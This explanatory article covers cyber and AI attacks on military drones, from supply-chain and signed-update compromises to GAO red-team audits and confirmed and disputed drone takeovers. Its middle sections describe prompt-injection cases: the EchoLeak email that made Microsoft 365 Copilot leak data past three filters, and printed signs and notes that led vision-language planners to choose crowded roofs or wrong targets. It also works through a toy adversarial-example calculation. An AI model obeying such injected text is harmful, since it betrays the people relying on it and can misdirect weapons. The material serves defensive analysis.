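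That article is mainly about the closest known case to an attack through an update server. Russian developers had written firmware called 1001 that makes civilian drones from the Chinese company DJI more useful in war. It removes the manufacturer's flight limits, improves resistance to false satellite signals and allows larger batteries. The developers said in 2025 that about 200,000 drones had received it. Users can't download 1001 themselves. Service centres install it from specially prepared laptops, which receive new versions from a remote server.

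In early July 2025, unidentified hackers broke into the distribution servers, put false messages on the laptops' screens and then disabled the system. The developers told operators to disconnect their laptops as a precaution. They also said nobody had compromised the firmware itself and called the risk of hidden malicious code "extremely low". They probably wanted to reassure their users, but the reporting contains no evidence against their claims.

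The hackers therefore reached the server and the laptops, but nobody has shown that they reached a drone. The figure of 200,000 counts all the drones that had ever received the firmware, not those affected by the attack. Still, the attack could do military harm without reaching a drone, because service centres couldn't convert more drones while their laptops weren't working. Later that month, hackers claimed a similar success against Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, and boasted that thousands of drones would not reach the front. teiss reported that the company admitted an attempted attack but denied any major disruption.

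If the hackers had replaced the firmware without showing false messages, the service centres might have installed it themselves. Mraz calls it a supply chain attack when an intruder uses a supplier to reach its customers. This appeals to attackers because customers have good reason to trust the supplier. The usual defence is to make the weapon check each update itself.

### When the signature is genuine

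The check relies on a digital signature. The developer has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. A signing computer uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the contents of the update. The drone stores the public key and uses it to confirm that the signature matches the update. If an intruder changes even one character of the update on the server or the laptop, the signature no longer matches and the drone refuses to install it.

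Requiring signed updates would block most of the route described so far. An attacker who controlled the engineer's computer, the update server and the crew's laptop would still have no way to make the drone accept altered firmware. Signed updates are therefore a standard design rule, but they protect only what the drone checks. If the designers require signatures for firmware but not for maps or target lists, an attacker can still alter the maps or lists.

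A signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed this particular file, but not that the file is safe. An attacker who steals the key can sign any file, and one who takes over the signing computer can submit a malicious update for signature without stealing the key.

Stuxnet used the first method. Some of its components were signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows treated them as legitimate. In a case discovered in 2020, hackers broke into the system that the American company SolarWinds used to build its network-management software, and added their code before the company signed the finished product. As many as 18,000 customers then installed an update with a genuine signature.

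A developer can make this harder by storing the secret key in a device that never releases it, keeping that device on a computer with no network connection, and requiring two people to approve each signature. Those precautions would not have helped SolarWinds' customers much, since two honest employees would have approved the corrupted program. To catch that kind of corruption, a second team can build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results before anyone signs. If someone has tampered with one of the two build systems, the programs will differ.

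After a key is stolen, the developer also has to send every drone a message to reject it. That message may take a long time to reach a drone stored in a crate.

### How likely is the whole chain?

Nobody has published reliable probabilities for these steps, but invented ones show how the chain works. Suppose that each malicious email has a 0.5 chance of giving the attacker control of an employee's computer. Once that has happened, the attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting through the office network, then a 0.1 chance of crossing to the laptop, planning system or update server, and finally a 0.1 chance of getting the weapon to accept a harmful file. The chance that one attempt succeeds all the way is

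0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

An attacker can try many times. Each attempt has a 0.999 chance of failing, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 9.5%.

Suppose the army puts a strict checking station between the office and the weapon's support systems, cutting the third probability from 0.1 to 0.001. The table also shows what happens if AI tools make the office network easy to cross, raising the second probability from 0.2 to 0.9.

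| Invented scenario | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| Strict checking station | 0.001% | about 0.1% |
| Office network easy to cross | 0.45% | about 36% |
| Both changes | 0.0045% | about 0.45% |

With the checking station in place, the overall chance stays below 1% even if the office network is very weak. Dividing the probability of any of the four links by 100 would reduce the overall chance equally, but the third link is the practical choice. A large company receives too many emails to examine each one closely, but only a few files a week need to cross to the drones, so someone can inspect them all.

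The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent, because a real attacker doesn't start afresh each time. With a 0.5 chance per email, ten emails are almost certain to capture at least one computer, and the attacker can then stay there and work on the later links. Each attempt from there has a 1 in 500 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 18%. The attacker also learns from failures, which raises the figure further. But a clumsy attempt may alert the defenders, who can then shut the attacker out.

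Repeated attempts can add almost nothing when they all face the same obstacle. Suppose any malicious email would reach a weapon at 1 base in 1,000, while the other 999 bases have no path from email to their weapons. One email to a randomly chosen base has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Sending 100 emails to that same base doesn't improve the chance, because either all of them would get through or none would.

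The links within a single attempt can also depend on each other. If an administrator uses the same password for the office network and the update server, an attacker who gets through the second link has already got through the third. In the starting example, that raises the chance of success to 1 in 100 per attempt, and to about 63% over 100 independent attempts. Similarly, a signature check is not a separate barrier if the signing computer is on the network the attacker has taken over.

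## Could a message mislead the AI itself?

A checking station or a digital signature can stop a malicious program before it reaches a weapon. These defenses do little against words or pictures that mislead an AI model, because such content can arrive in a valid file or appear on a roadside sign.

In prompt injection, an AI model treats an outsider's text or images as instructions. This affects systems built on language models, such as office assistants and some experimental robots. Image-recognition software has a different weakness. It can mistake a lorry for a tank if someone alters the lorry's appearance in the right way. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

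### No coding error needed

A malformed map file works on the imagined drone only if the attacker has found a programming error in its mission computer's software. The attacker then gains access to everything the hijacked program could use, until the developers fix the error.

Suppose the drone's mission computer uses a language model to plan its search, and the model receives the crew's orders along with a summary of local reports. An attacker gets a sentence into one of those reports telling the drone to search a different village. The file is valid and the program loads it correctly. But the model plans from all the text it receives, so it may follow the attacker's sentence instead of the crew's order. The developers can't fix this by correcting a faulty line of code, because there isn't one. The attacker can only cause actions that the model can trigger, but doesn't need to know anything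 about the drone's memory or processor.

A language model can be misled because it receives orders and information as one long sequence of text. Developers can label the text that comes from outside and train the model to respect the labels, but training only makes the model more likely to do so. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with attacks on databases, which developers can block by requiring a strict format that ordinary language doesn't have.

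If a military product uses a commercial model, an attacker can test different wordings of a message on the same model at home.

### EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral describe a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential information by sending a single email.

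The email looked like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email as background and added it to its prompt alongside internal documents. The email's wording then led Copilot to include an image in its answer and put confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's computer fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The attack required the employee to use Copilot but not to click on anything.

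Microsoft had a filter to detect injected instructions, another to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The researchers got past all three. The last two had fairly conventional flaws. The link filter missed one way of writing a link, and a Microsoft service on the approved list could pass requests on to other sites.

Aim Security reported the problem privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on June 11 and knew of no real attacks. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping such links and images from outside content and, reportedly, adding an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

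These repairs closed the route the data had taken out, but they couldn't guarantee that Copilot would ignore the next cleverly worded email. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which an email could make the assistant collect data from an inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had a version of the attack that needed no click.

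EchoLeak could only disclose information, but if an assistant can also edit a mission file, the same kind of email could change where a drone goes.

### Signs that mislead robots

Robots can encounter such messages in the street. Some experimental robots choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed signs could control that choice. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5 on more than 100 images of drone landings, street scenes and cars seen from the air.

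In the landing task, the drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. GPT-4o chose the crowded roof in about 73% of trials when there was a sign on it, and in none when there wasn't. InternVL2.5 chose the crowded roof in 66% of trials with a sign and 16% without one. The signs worked almost as well on GPT-4o in pictures that the researchers had not used to design them. In a flight simulator, where the hazard was debris rather than a crowd, a sign diverted the drone to the wrong roof in 92% of runs.

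The result closest to a targeting error came from a drone program that searches for a vehicle that matches a description. When researchers asked it to find a particular police force's patrol car, lettering on a civilian car made the program accept the wrong car in 92% of trials with GPT-4o.

The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward in 4% of cases without a sign, and in 88% or 93% with one, depending on where the sign was. InternVL2.5's error rate rose from 17% to 54% or 42%. In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision, but the model still treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

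These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers knew the robot's task and standing instructions, could practise on the same models, and adjusted the colours as well as the words. With plain black-and-white lettering, the landing attack on GPT-4o worked only about a quarter of the time.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with simple notes. They photographed a real robot's table, with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan where a piece of fruit should go. Each photograph included one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting. They ran 5,670 trials, but no robot moved.

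The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused an error of this kind, and notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked either. Notes disguised as system, operator or safety orders worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. Explaining the sorting rule in full made both models easier to mislead, apparently because it gave the notes a rule to replace.

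The researchers split each success rate into two parts:

chance of success ≈ chance that the model mentions the note × chance that it follows a note it has mentioned.

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%, and for Qwen it is 0.242 × 0.207, or about 5%. Qwen mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but its lower figure came mostly from rarely following them.

All the models in these two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026. But more capable models aren't automatically safer. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, and found that those with better spatial perception tended to follow malicious signs more readily than helpful ones.

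### Pictures that a classifier gets wrong

Burbano and colleagues point out that written commands have no effect on simpler recognition software. A program that can only draw boxes around objects and label them "tank" or "lorry" cannot follow an order, so an attacker has to make it mislabel an object instead.

Suppose a very simple classifier takes a picture with 10,000 pixels, multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 255, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "tank". A picture of a lorry scores −150, well below the threshold for "tank".

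An attacker who knows the weights makes each pixel 2 units brighter where the weight is positive and 2 units darker where it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to the score, so all 10,000 changes add 200. The lorry now scores +50 and is labelled a tank, although nobody looking at the picture would notice the difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 2.

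Real recognition networks are much more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in a similar way. The trick is harder against a moving weapon because the changes must line up with the right weights, and if the camera shifts slightly, many of them start to cancel out. An attacker who can't edit the camera's picture also has to put the pattern on a real object, where distance, angle, shadow and mud all change how it looks to the camera.

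Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical markings on stop signs reliably fooled classifiers. But Burbano and colleagues note that subtle alterations often fail in real conditions, and that size and viewing angle limit the use of conspicuous printed patches to steer a robot through a language model. A vehicle may fill a few dozen pixels of a drone's camera image at first and thousands later, so a pattern that works at one distance may fail at another.

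The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal. A pattern meant to hide a tank must keep working throughout the drone's approach, while one meant to make a civilian lorry look like a target may only need to work long enough to trigger an attack, unless the software keeps checking. An enemy with a captured drone could test either kind of pattern on the real software, which is one reason Russell thought that software so valuable. The chance of a wrong strike also depends on the flight path, the other sensors and any later checks, so laboratory error rates don't directly measure it.

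### Where armies use language models

Based on public evidence in 2026, language models are mainly found in the software people use to plan and command operations. There is much less evidence that they choose targets on board weapons already in service.

The largest system of this kind is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines military data for analysts and commanders. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). When NATO announced its own version in 2025, it listed large language models among the system's AI applications. Maven may not use a language model for every task, though, and much of the work of finding objects in images needs only a classifier.

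MIT Lincoln Laboratory has also built a prototype team of AI agents for mission planning. The project began with the idea of a language model that retrieves outside information before answering. Copilot read the malicious email through this kind of retrieval.

Other projects use language models to pass on orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that could turn a commander's speech, text or touch into actions by uncrewed vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). On November 19, it said it had advanced the program, which would let one person direct a mixed drone fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

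OpenAI's part in a related drone-swarm trial was apparently narrow. Two unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital ones, with no role in weapons integration or targeting authority. This is a meaningful limit, but a wrong translation could still send drones to the wrong place.

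Some developers want to bring the models closer to the vehicle. Scout AI, a Californian company, has filmed a demonstration in which its Fury model turned a commander's objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. New Atlas describes Fury as a language model or a vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and words into a robot's actions. In civilian research, *VLN-Pilot* (2026) uses models such as GPT and Gemini to fly an indoor drone in place of a human pilot. These projects show that the approach is feasible, but not that armies have fielded it in weapons.

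An autonomous weapon doesn't need a language model. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that selected and hit a target using a map that people had drawn. Ordinary recognition software could do this. If the drone relies on such software, a false pattern or an altered map would be a bigger concern than a written command.

### How outside text could get near a targeting decision

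Intelligence analysis is the most exposed use because its purpose is to process material from outsiders, such as intercepted messages, captured documents, social media posts and photographs with writing in them. An enemy who expects the other side to collect this material can put misleading text in it.

Armies have always planted false information, such as a report that tanks are in a village. An analyst can weigh that report against other evidence, but an instruction inserted through prompt injection might make the software leave out every report that contradicts the false one.

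Such an instruction in an intercepted message might lead an intelligence assistant to write a distorted summary. A planning agent could then use the summary to propose a target, an officer could approve the proposal, and command software could send the order to the drones. The planning agent receives the enemy's text in an internal summary, so a rule against trusting outside text may no longer catch it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but each kind of software in the example is in use or under development.

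Speed makes the officer's job harder. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool with obvious military appeal, but an officer who receives a proposal in seconds may feel pressure to approve it nearly as quickly. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate its results.

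Voice-command software carries less risk if it receives only the words of an authorised commander. Developers could make it more useful by also giving it intelligence summaries or descriptions of what the drones' cameras see, but this would increase the risk.

### How well the defences work

Developers can try to separate instructions from data, restrict what the model may trigger, and check its output independently. Samarakoon and colleagues tested two ways of doing the first and one form of checking. The table gives the share of misleading notes that still succeeded.

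| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the picture | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages overstate how well the defences would work against a determined attacker. Even after the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore text in the picture, two of the notes still worked every time with the most detailed command. An attacker who discovered this would use only those two. Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but the trials reused the same 20 notes, none of which was designed to escape the text detector.

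Covering text also removes useful information, such as a road-closure sign that a delivery robot needs to read. Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences made robots ignore too many helpful signs. Their own design describes the scene and decides what to do in separate steps, and assesses whether each visual message is reliable. It kept more than 95% of the helpful responses and cut the success rate of misleading signs to about 3%.

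A 3% failure rate is still high for a weapon. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then reuse the sign that worked.

Burbano and colleagues argue that authenticating instructions is practical only when a robot has a known set of people to obey. An army's weapons meet that condition, unlike delivery robots on a public street, so they can be designed to accept orders only through an authenticated channel and never from a sign. They may still need to recognise the marking on a hospital, so designers could allow writing and symbols in the scene to cancel an attack but never to start or redirect one. An enemy could abuse this by painting hospital markings on a tank, but that would usually only stop the weapon from attacking it.

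Restricting what a model can trigger has no single success rate, because the benefit depends on what the designers still let it do. Suppose the imagined drone's model can suggest search routes, but separate software rejects any route outside the map boundary, and the model can't change the boundary or the target list. A misleading sign could waste the drone's time or steer it towards the wrong part of the permitted area, but it couldn't send the drone to another town. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, and engineers can test that code or prove it correct far more easily than a learned model.

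Independent checks work best when they rely on different evidence. A second query to the same model will have many of the same weaknesses. In Samarakoon's test, the failures that remained with Gemini came mostly from notes posing as safety or calibration notices. A thermal camera would be a better check on a painted lorry, because paint that imitates a tank in visible light won't necessarily imitate its heat. For a target identified from an intercepted message, the officer would need to see the original, know where it came from and have enough time to read it.

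## Have real weapons been taken over?

The experiments with misleading signs used research robots, photographs and simulators. The strongest public evidence about weapons that armies buy comes from the United States, where hired testers have repeatedly taken control of systems in authorised tests. In confirmed attacks, outsiders have watched drone video, broken into support networks and taken over commercial drones. There is no public case of anyone hacking an armed autonomous weapon and making it attack.

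### The tests behind the 2018 audit

For its 2018 audit, GAO read a selection of reports by red teams, which are groups hired to attack a system as an enemy would. The teams had tested American weapons between 2012 and 2017. GAO found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities, flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job.

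In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, the team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, which suggests that little care went into choosing it. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months on the same password.

One team took over the operators' terminals, which let it watch their screens live and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling the operators to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams found they could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes of it.

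The testers rarely needed advanced methods. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four skill levels, and the teams used tools and techniques from the lower three. Some teams used free software from the internet. On some weapons, a simple scan, normally used only to gather information, shut down parts of the system. One team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

Sensible precautions often failed because they were poorly implemented. For example, one weapon gave ordinary users fewer privileges than administrators but sent its internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those messages and log in as the administrator.

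Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not people with physical access, such as a visitor touring a ship. But testers often got in through known flaws. Besides the programme that had fixed only 1 of 20 known flaws, GAO describes a test in which the team used 10 vulnerabilities that earlier testers had reported.

The operators' failure to notice the intrusions is perhaps more worrying than the flaws. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. One weapon had an alarm that identified the intruders, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a different weapon to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because they were used to unexplained crashes. Several systems logged the intrusions, but nobody read the logs.

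Noticing an intrusion didn't always help the operators either. In one test, they saw the intruders and tried to block them, but the team easily got around it. In another, they needed outside help to restore the weapon. The worst case for a hacked weapon depends on nobody noticing in time to stop it, and that condition was easy to meet in many of these tests.

### What the audit can't show

GAO withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons, so readers can't tell which, if any, were autonomous, or which were weapons in the everyday sense. GAO's term also covers ships, radios and satellites, so "full control" of a system might mean control of a missile launcher or of a radio network. GAO doesn't describe any team aiming or firing a weapon.

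The systems were also still under development, so their builders had a chance to fix the flaws before any soldier used the weapons. GAO warns that some of the flaws may no longer exist, and that each of its examples comes from a single system and doesn't apply to all weapons.

Some programme officials thought the tests were unrealistic. Officials in one programme complained that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have, and officials in another objected that the testers had asked for details of the system's design. The test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected these complaints. They argued that an enemy has no two-week deadline, so giving testers a head start makes up for the months or years a real attacker could spend on research.

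That reply is convincing for a hostile state, which could steal the design or capture a working example, but weaker for an amateur or a small armed group. Even so, an attacker doesn't need inside information to use a default password that anyone can look up, or to get past an alarm that everyone ignores.

In other ways, the tests probably made the weapons look more secure than they were. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours. Teams looked for the easiest way in and didn't try to find every other one. They generally left out special components such as industrial control systems, and none of the tests covered counterfeit parts. In at least one case, the weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. A malicious email would probably start on that kind of network, so the audit provides little evidence of how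 often the email route would work.

Some weapons had never had a security test. The officials responsible for them often told GAO that the weapons were secure anyway, and pointed to the precautions they had installed.

### Has security improved since then?

By 2021, GAO had found that the Pentagon programmes it examined had carried out or planned more cybersecurity tests during development than earlier ones had. But three of the five programmes it reviewed had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, despite the department's own guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

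GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to issue guidance on writing such requirements into contracts. The Army published its guidance in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

Meanwhile, red teams kept succeeding. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in its report for 2022 that years of assessments supported the assumption that enemies had already breached the department's networks. It added that shortages of people and resources limited its ability to imitate a hostile state's hackers. A year later, DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" radio attacks had critically disrupted missions. A drone's radio can give attackers a way in even when the drone has no internet connection.

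DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has the latest figures. The office judged whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack. Six were, two were partly survivable and four were not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed.

The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of improvement because the later figure covers only 12 systems. If two of the six that passed had failed, the share would have been 33%. The rating also covers other threats, including physical attack and jamming, so it doesn't measure resistance to hacking alone. These totals don't separate autonomous weapons from other systems either.

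DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. It found that cyber testers were barred from some networks and subsystems, among other limitations. It also wants more trained people for its red teams.

That may be hard to get. GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining officials told GAO they were now responsible for more weapons, often outside their own fields. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO had not confirmed any such case.

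Some programmes also seem to be testing too late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed cybersecurity assessments before key decisions than in the previous year. Among 19 programmes on a faster purchasing route, only four had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving to another route, compared with three of 12 the year before.

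The Air Force is replacing the B-52 bomber's engines and radar in two separate programmes. It plans to run two key cybersecurity tests in each programme after production has begun. GAO points out that flaws are harder to fix at that stage because there is less time and money left before the equipment enters service.

Most of the programmes GAO surveyed also have no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every attempt at access, even from inside its own network. This would directly address the weakness exposed in the kind of test where a team got in at one point and then moved freely. The Pentagon has said it will write zero-trust guidance specifically for weapons. Some programmes told GAO they didn't need a strategy because their systems had no network connection, but that argument is risky because files can still reach an unconnected system on a USB stick.

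In 2025, the Army was testing a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril led the team that built it, and its partners included Palantir and Microsoft. In a September memo, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated the prototype "very high risk" and wrote that the Army couldn't control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

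Reuters and other outlets reported on the memo in early October. The Army replied that it had already dealt with the worst problems and that the review was meant to find them early. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. As far as the public record shows, nobody had broken into the network. The network isn't a weapon, but a command network like it could pass a false target or order to many weapons at once.

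The recent reports suggest that the Pentagon understands the problem much better than it did in 2012 but still often fails to fix it before weapons enter production. They don't show whether two testers could still take over a typical weapon in a day, because they mostly give totals rather than describe individual attacks, as the 2018 audit did.

### Confirmed attacks

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been intercepting video from American Predator drones. They used SkyGrabber, a $26 program made for collecting files from satellite internet connections. The drones transmitted their video without encryption, so the militants didn't have to break into anything. American forces found the recordings on captured laptops.

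Officials had known about the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to use it. They said there was no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with a flight. This was therefore the mildest kind of compromise, but it could still make a mission fail, since people who can see what a drone sees may learn when to move. The case also shows an enemy using cheap consumer software against an armed aircraft, although the weakness was a missing precaution rather than a flaw in a shared component.

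A much larger breach came to light in November 2026. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026) that unidentified hackers had broken into a platform that runs scores of Air Force applications. One combines radar and other air-defence data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations. Staff had discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the system.

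One source said the hackers had used a software vulnerability to reach the platform's control plane, the part from which administrators manage everything else. In theory, that access could have let them check which aircraft were ready to fly or follow the movement of spare parts. Reuters couldn't establish whether they did so, how far they got or whether they stole any data. All five of its sources were anonymous. The Air Force declined to discuss specific systems and did not deny the breach.

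In response, the Air Force blocked updates to applications on the platform, so its personnel couldn't install fixes just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. An attack on a support system can thus leave other software exposed for longer, even if the attacker never touches that software.

In 2023, Cloud One's managers boasted of a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempted intrusions. But such a record includes only the attacks that somebody noticed, as GAO's red teams had shown years earlier.

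Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that the hackers reached a weapon. There is also no sign that the malware at Creech Air Force Base in 2011 reached one. In both cases, the attack got near weapons through fairly ordinary computer systems.

Outsiders do take control of small commercial drones in flight, and companies sell equipment for this. The Israeli company D-Fend Solutions, for example, makes EnforceAir for police, armed forces and other agencies that need to remove unwanted drones. EnforceAir detects the radio link between a drone and its pilot, identifies the type of link, and sends commands that the drone accepts. The EnforceAir operator can then land the drone in a safe place.

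This works because the drone does not properly check who sent a command. The usual protection is command authentication, a cryptographic check that a command comes from an authorised sender and has not been altered. If a drone lacks this check, or its designers made a mistake in it, someone else can use their own transmitter to take control from the pilot. The companies keep the details secret because drone makers would otherwise repair the weaknesses.

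Counter-drone equipment is the best evidence that a stranger can fully control a drone outside a laboratory. It works on many of the commercial models that armies use to watch the enemy and drop grenades, so the method has clear military value. But the equipment works only on radio links that its makers have studied, and it can't control a drone that ignores radio commands in flight, as an autonomous weapon may. Landing a drone is also much simpler than getting its recognition software to choose a new target.

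Hired attackers have gone further in research tests, including one on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter, but they had permission and help that an enemy wouldn't have.

### The disputed cases

In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret reconnaissance drone. Iranian officials said their electronic warfare specialists had taken control of it and brought it down. American officials acknowledged losing the drone but blamed a malfunction.

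The most detailed version of Iran's account came from an engineer who spoke anonymously to The Christian Science Monitor. The engineer said that Iran first jammed the drone's communications, so that its autopilot tried to fly home, and then sent false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. A small difference in elevation between the two sites supposedly caused the damage to the drone's underside.

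The aircraft's condition gives this story some support, since a drone that fell from a great height should have been in pieces. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin also showed that the basic method could work on a simpler target, using counterfeit satellite signals to misdirect a small civilian helicopter drone.

However, that drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals. American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are far harder to counterfeit, and an aircraft like the Sentinel would probably also carry motion sensors that let it estimate its position without satellites. Iran would have had to defeat or confuse both. A drone that has lost its link can also glide down and land fairly gently by itself. Iran had an obvious motive to claim a technical triumph, as did the United States to deny it.

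The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Even if the engineer's account is correct, it describes jamming and spoofing, which wouldn't have required breaking into the drone's computers. The Sentinel was also unarmed. Its loss was still serious, because Iran could study the drone and later built aircraft closely modelled on it.

A weaker claim involves a German Patriot missile battery in Turkey. Patriot batteries can fire at incoming missiles automatically, so they fall under the broad American definition of an autonomous weapon. In July 2015, the German magazine Behörden Spiegel reported that the battery had carried out "unexplained" orders, and suggested that hackers might be responsible. But the magazine didn't establish what the orders were, and the German defence ministry said it had no evidence of an attack. Without records from the battery, there is little reason to believe the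 story.

### Has a hacked weapon ever attacked anyone?

There is no public case of someone hacking an armed autonomous weapon and making it attack a target. Each confirmed case lacks at least one part of that description. Cloud One isn't a weapon. The militants in Iraq watched an armed drone's video but didn't control the drone. Owners of counter-drone equipment do take control of drones, but mostly commercial ones flown by people.

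Spoofing has probably come closer than hacking to taking over a real weapon. In late 2024, Russian Shahed attack drones repeatedly strayed into Belarus, and press reports credited Ukrainian electronic warfare units, which were sending the drones false satellite signals. The drones flew without a pilot, but they generally headed for coordinates that their crews had entered before launch, so they didn't select their own targets. Spoofing them also didn't require access to their computers.

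Secrecy makes the answer less certain. GAO removed identifying details from its audit and gave Congress a classified briefing. DOT&E has put its cyber findings on the F-22A fighter in a classified report and plans to do the same for the MH-139A helicopter, which protects nuclear missile bases. The American government would surely try to withhold news of a successful enemy attack, since it withholds the results of its own tests.

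The attacker would often want to keep quiet too, because publicity would lead the victim to look for the vulnerability and patch it. Sometimes even the victim might not know about the attack. Operators who are used to unexplained crashes could easily blame bad software for the loss of a sabotaged drone, and the wreckage may lie in enemy territory where they can't examine it.

But some kinds of attack are harder to keep secret than others. If a weapon attacked its own side, there would be casualties, witnesses and probably an investigation. The hackers might also want to publicize their success, as Iran did with the Sentinel. A drone that failed to find its target would attract much less attention.

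Suppose, for illustration, that a hacked weapon's attack on its own troops has an 80% chance of becoming public, while quiet sabotage has a 10% chance. If there had been three independent cases of each, the chance of hearing about none of the attacks would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of hearing about none of the sabotage would be 0.9³, or about 73%. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence that hacked weapons haven't often attacked their own troops, but very weak evidence that enemies haven't sabotaged any.

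The lack of known takeovers is weak evidence about the future. Until recently, few armies used small drones that choose their own targets, so hackers had few to attack and little reason to spend months learning how one worked. The drones that did see combat often flew once and exploded, which left little time for an intruder and little to examine afterwards.

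## Does autonomy make a hacked weapon more dangerous?

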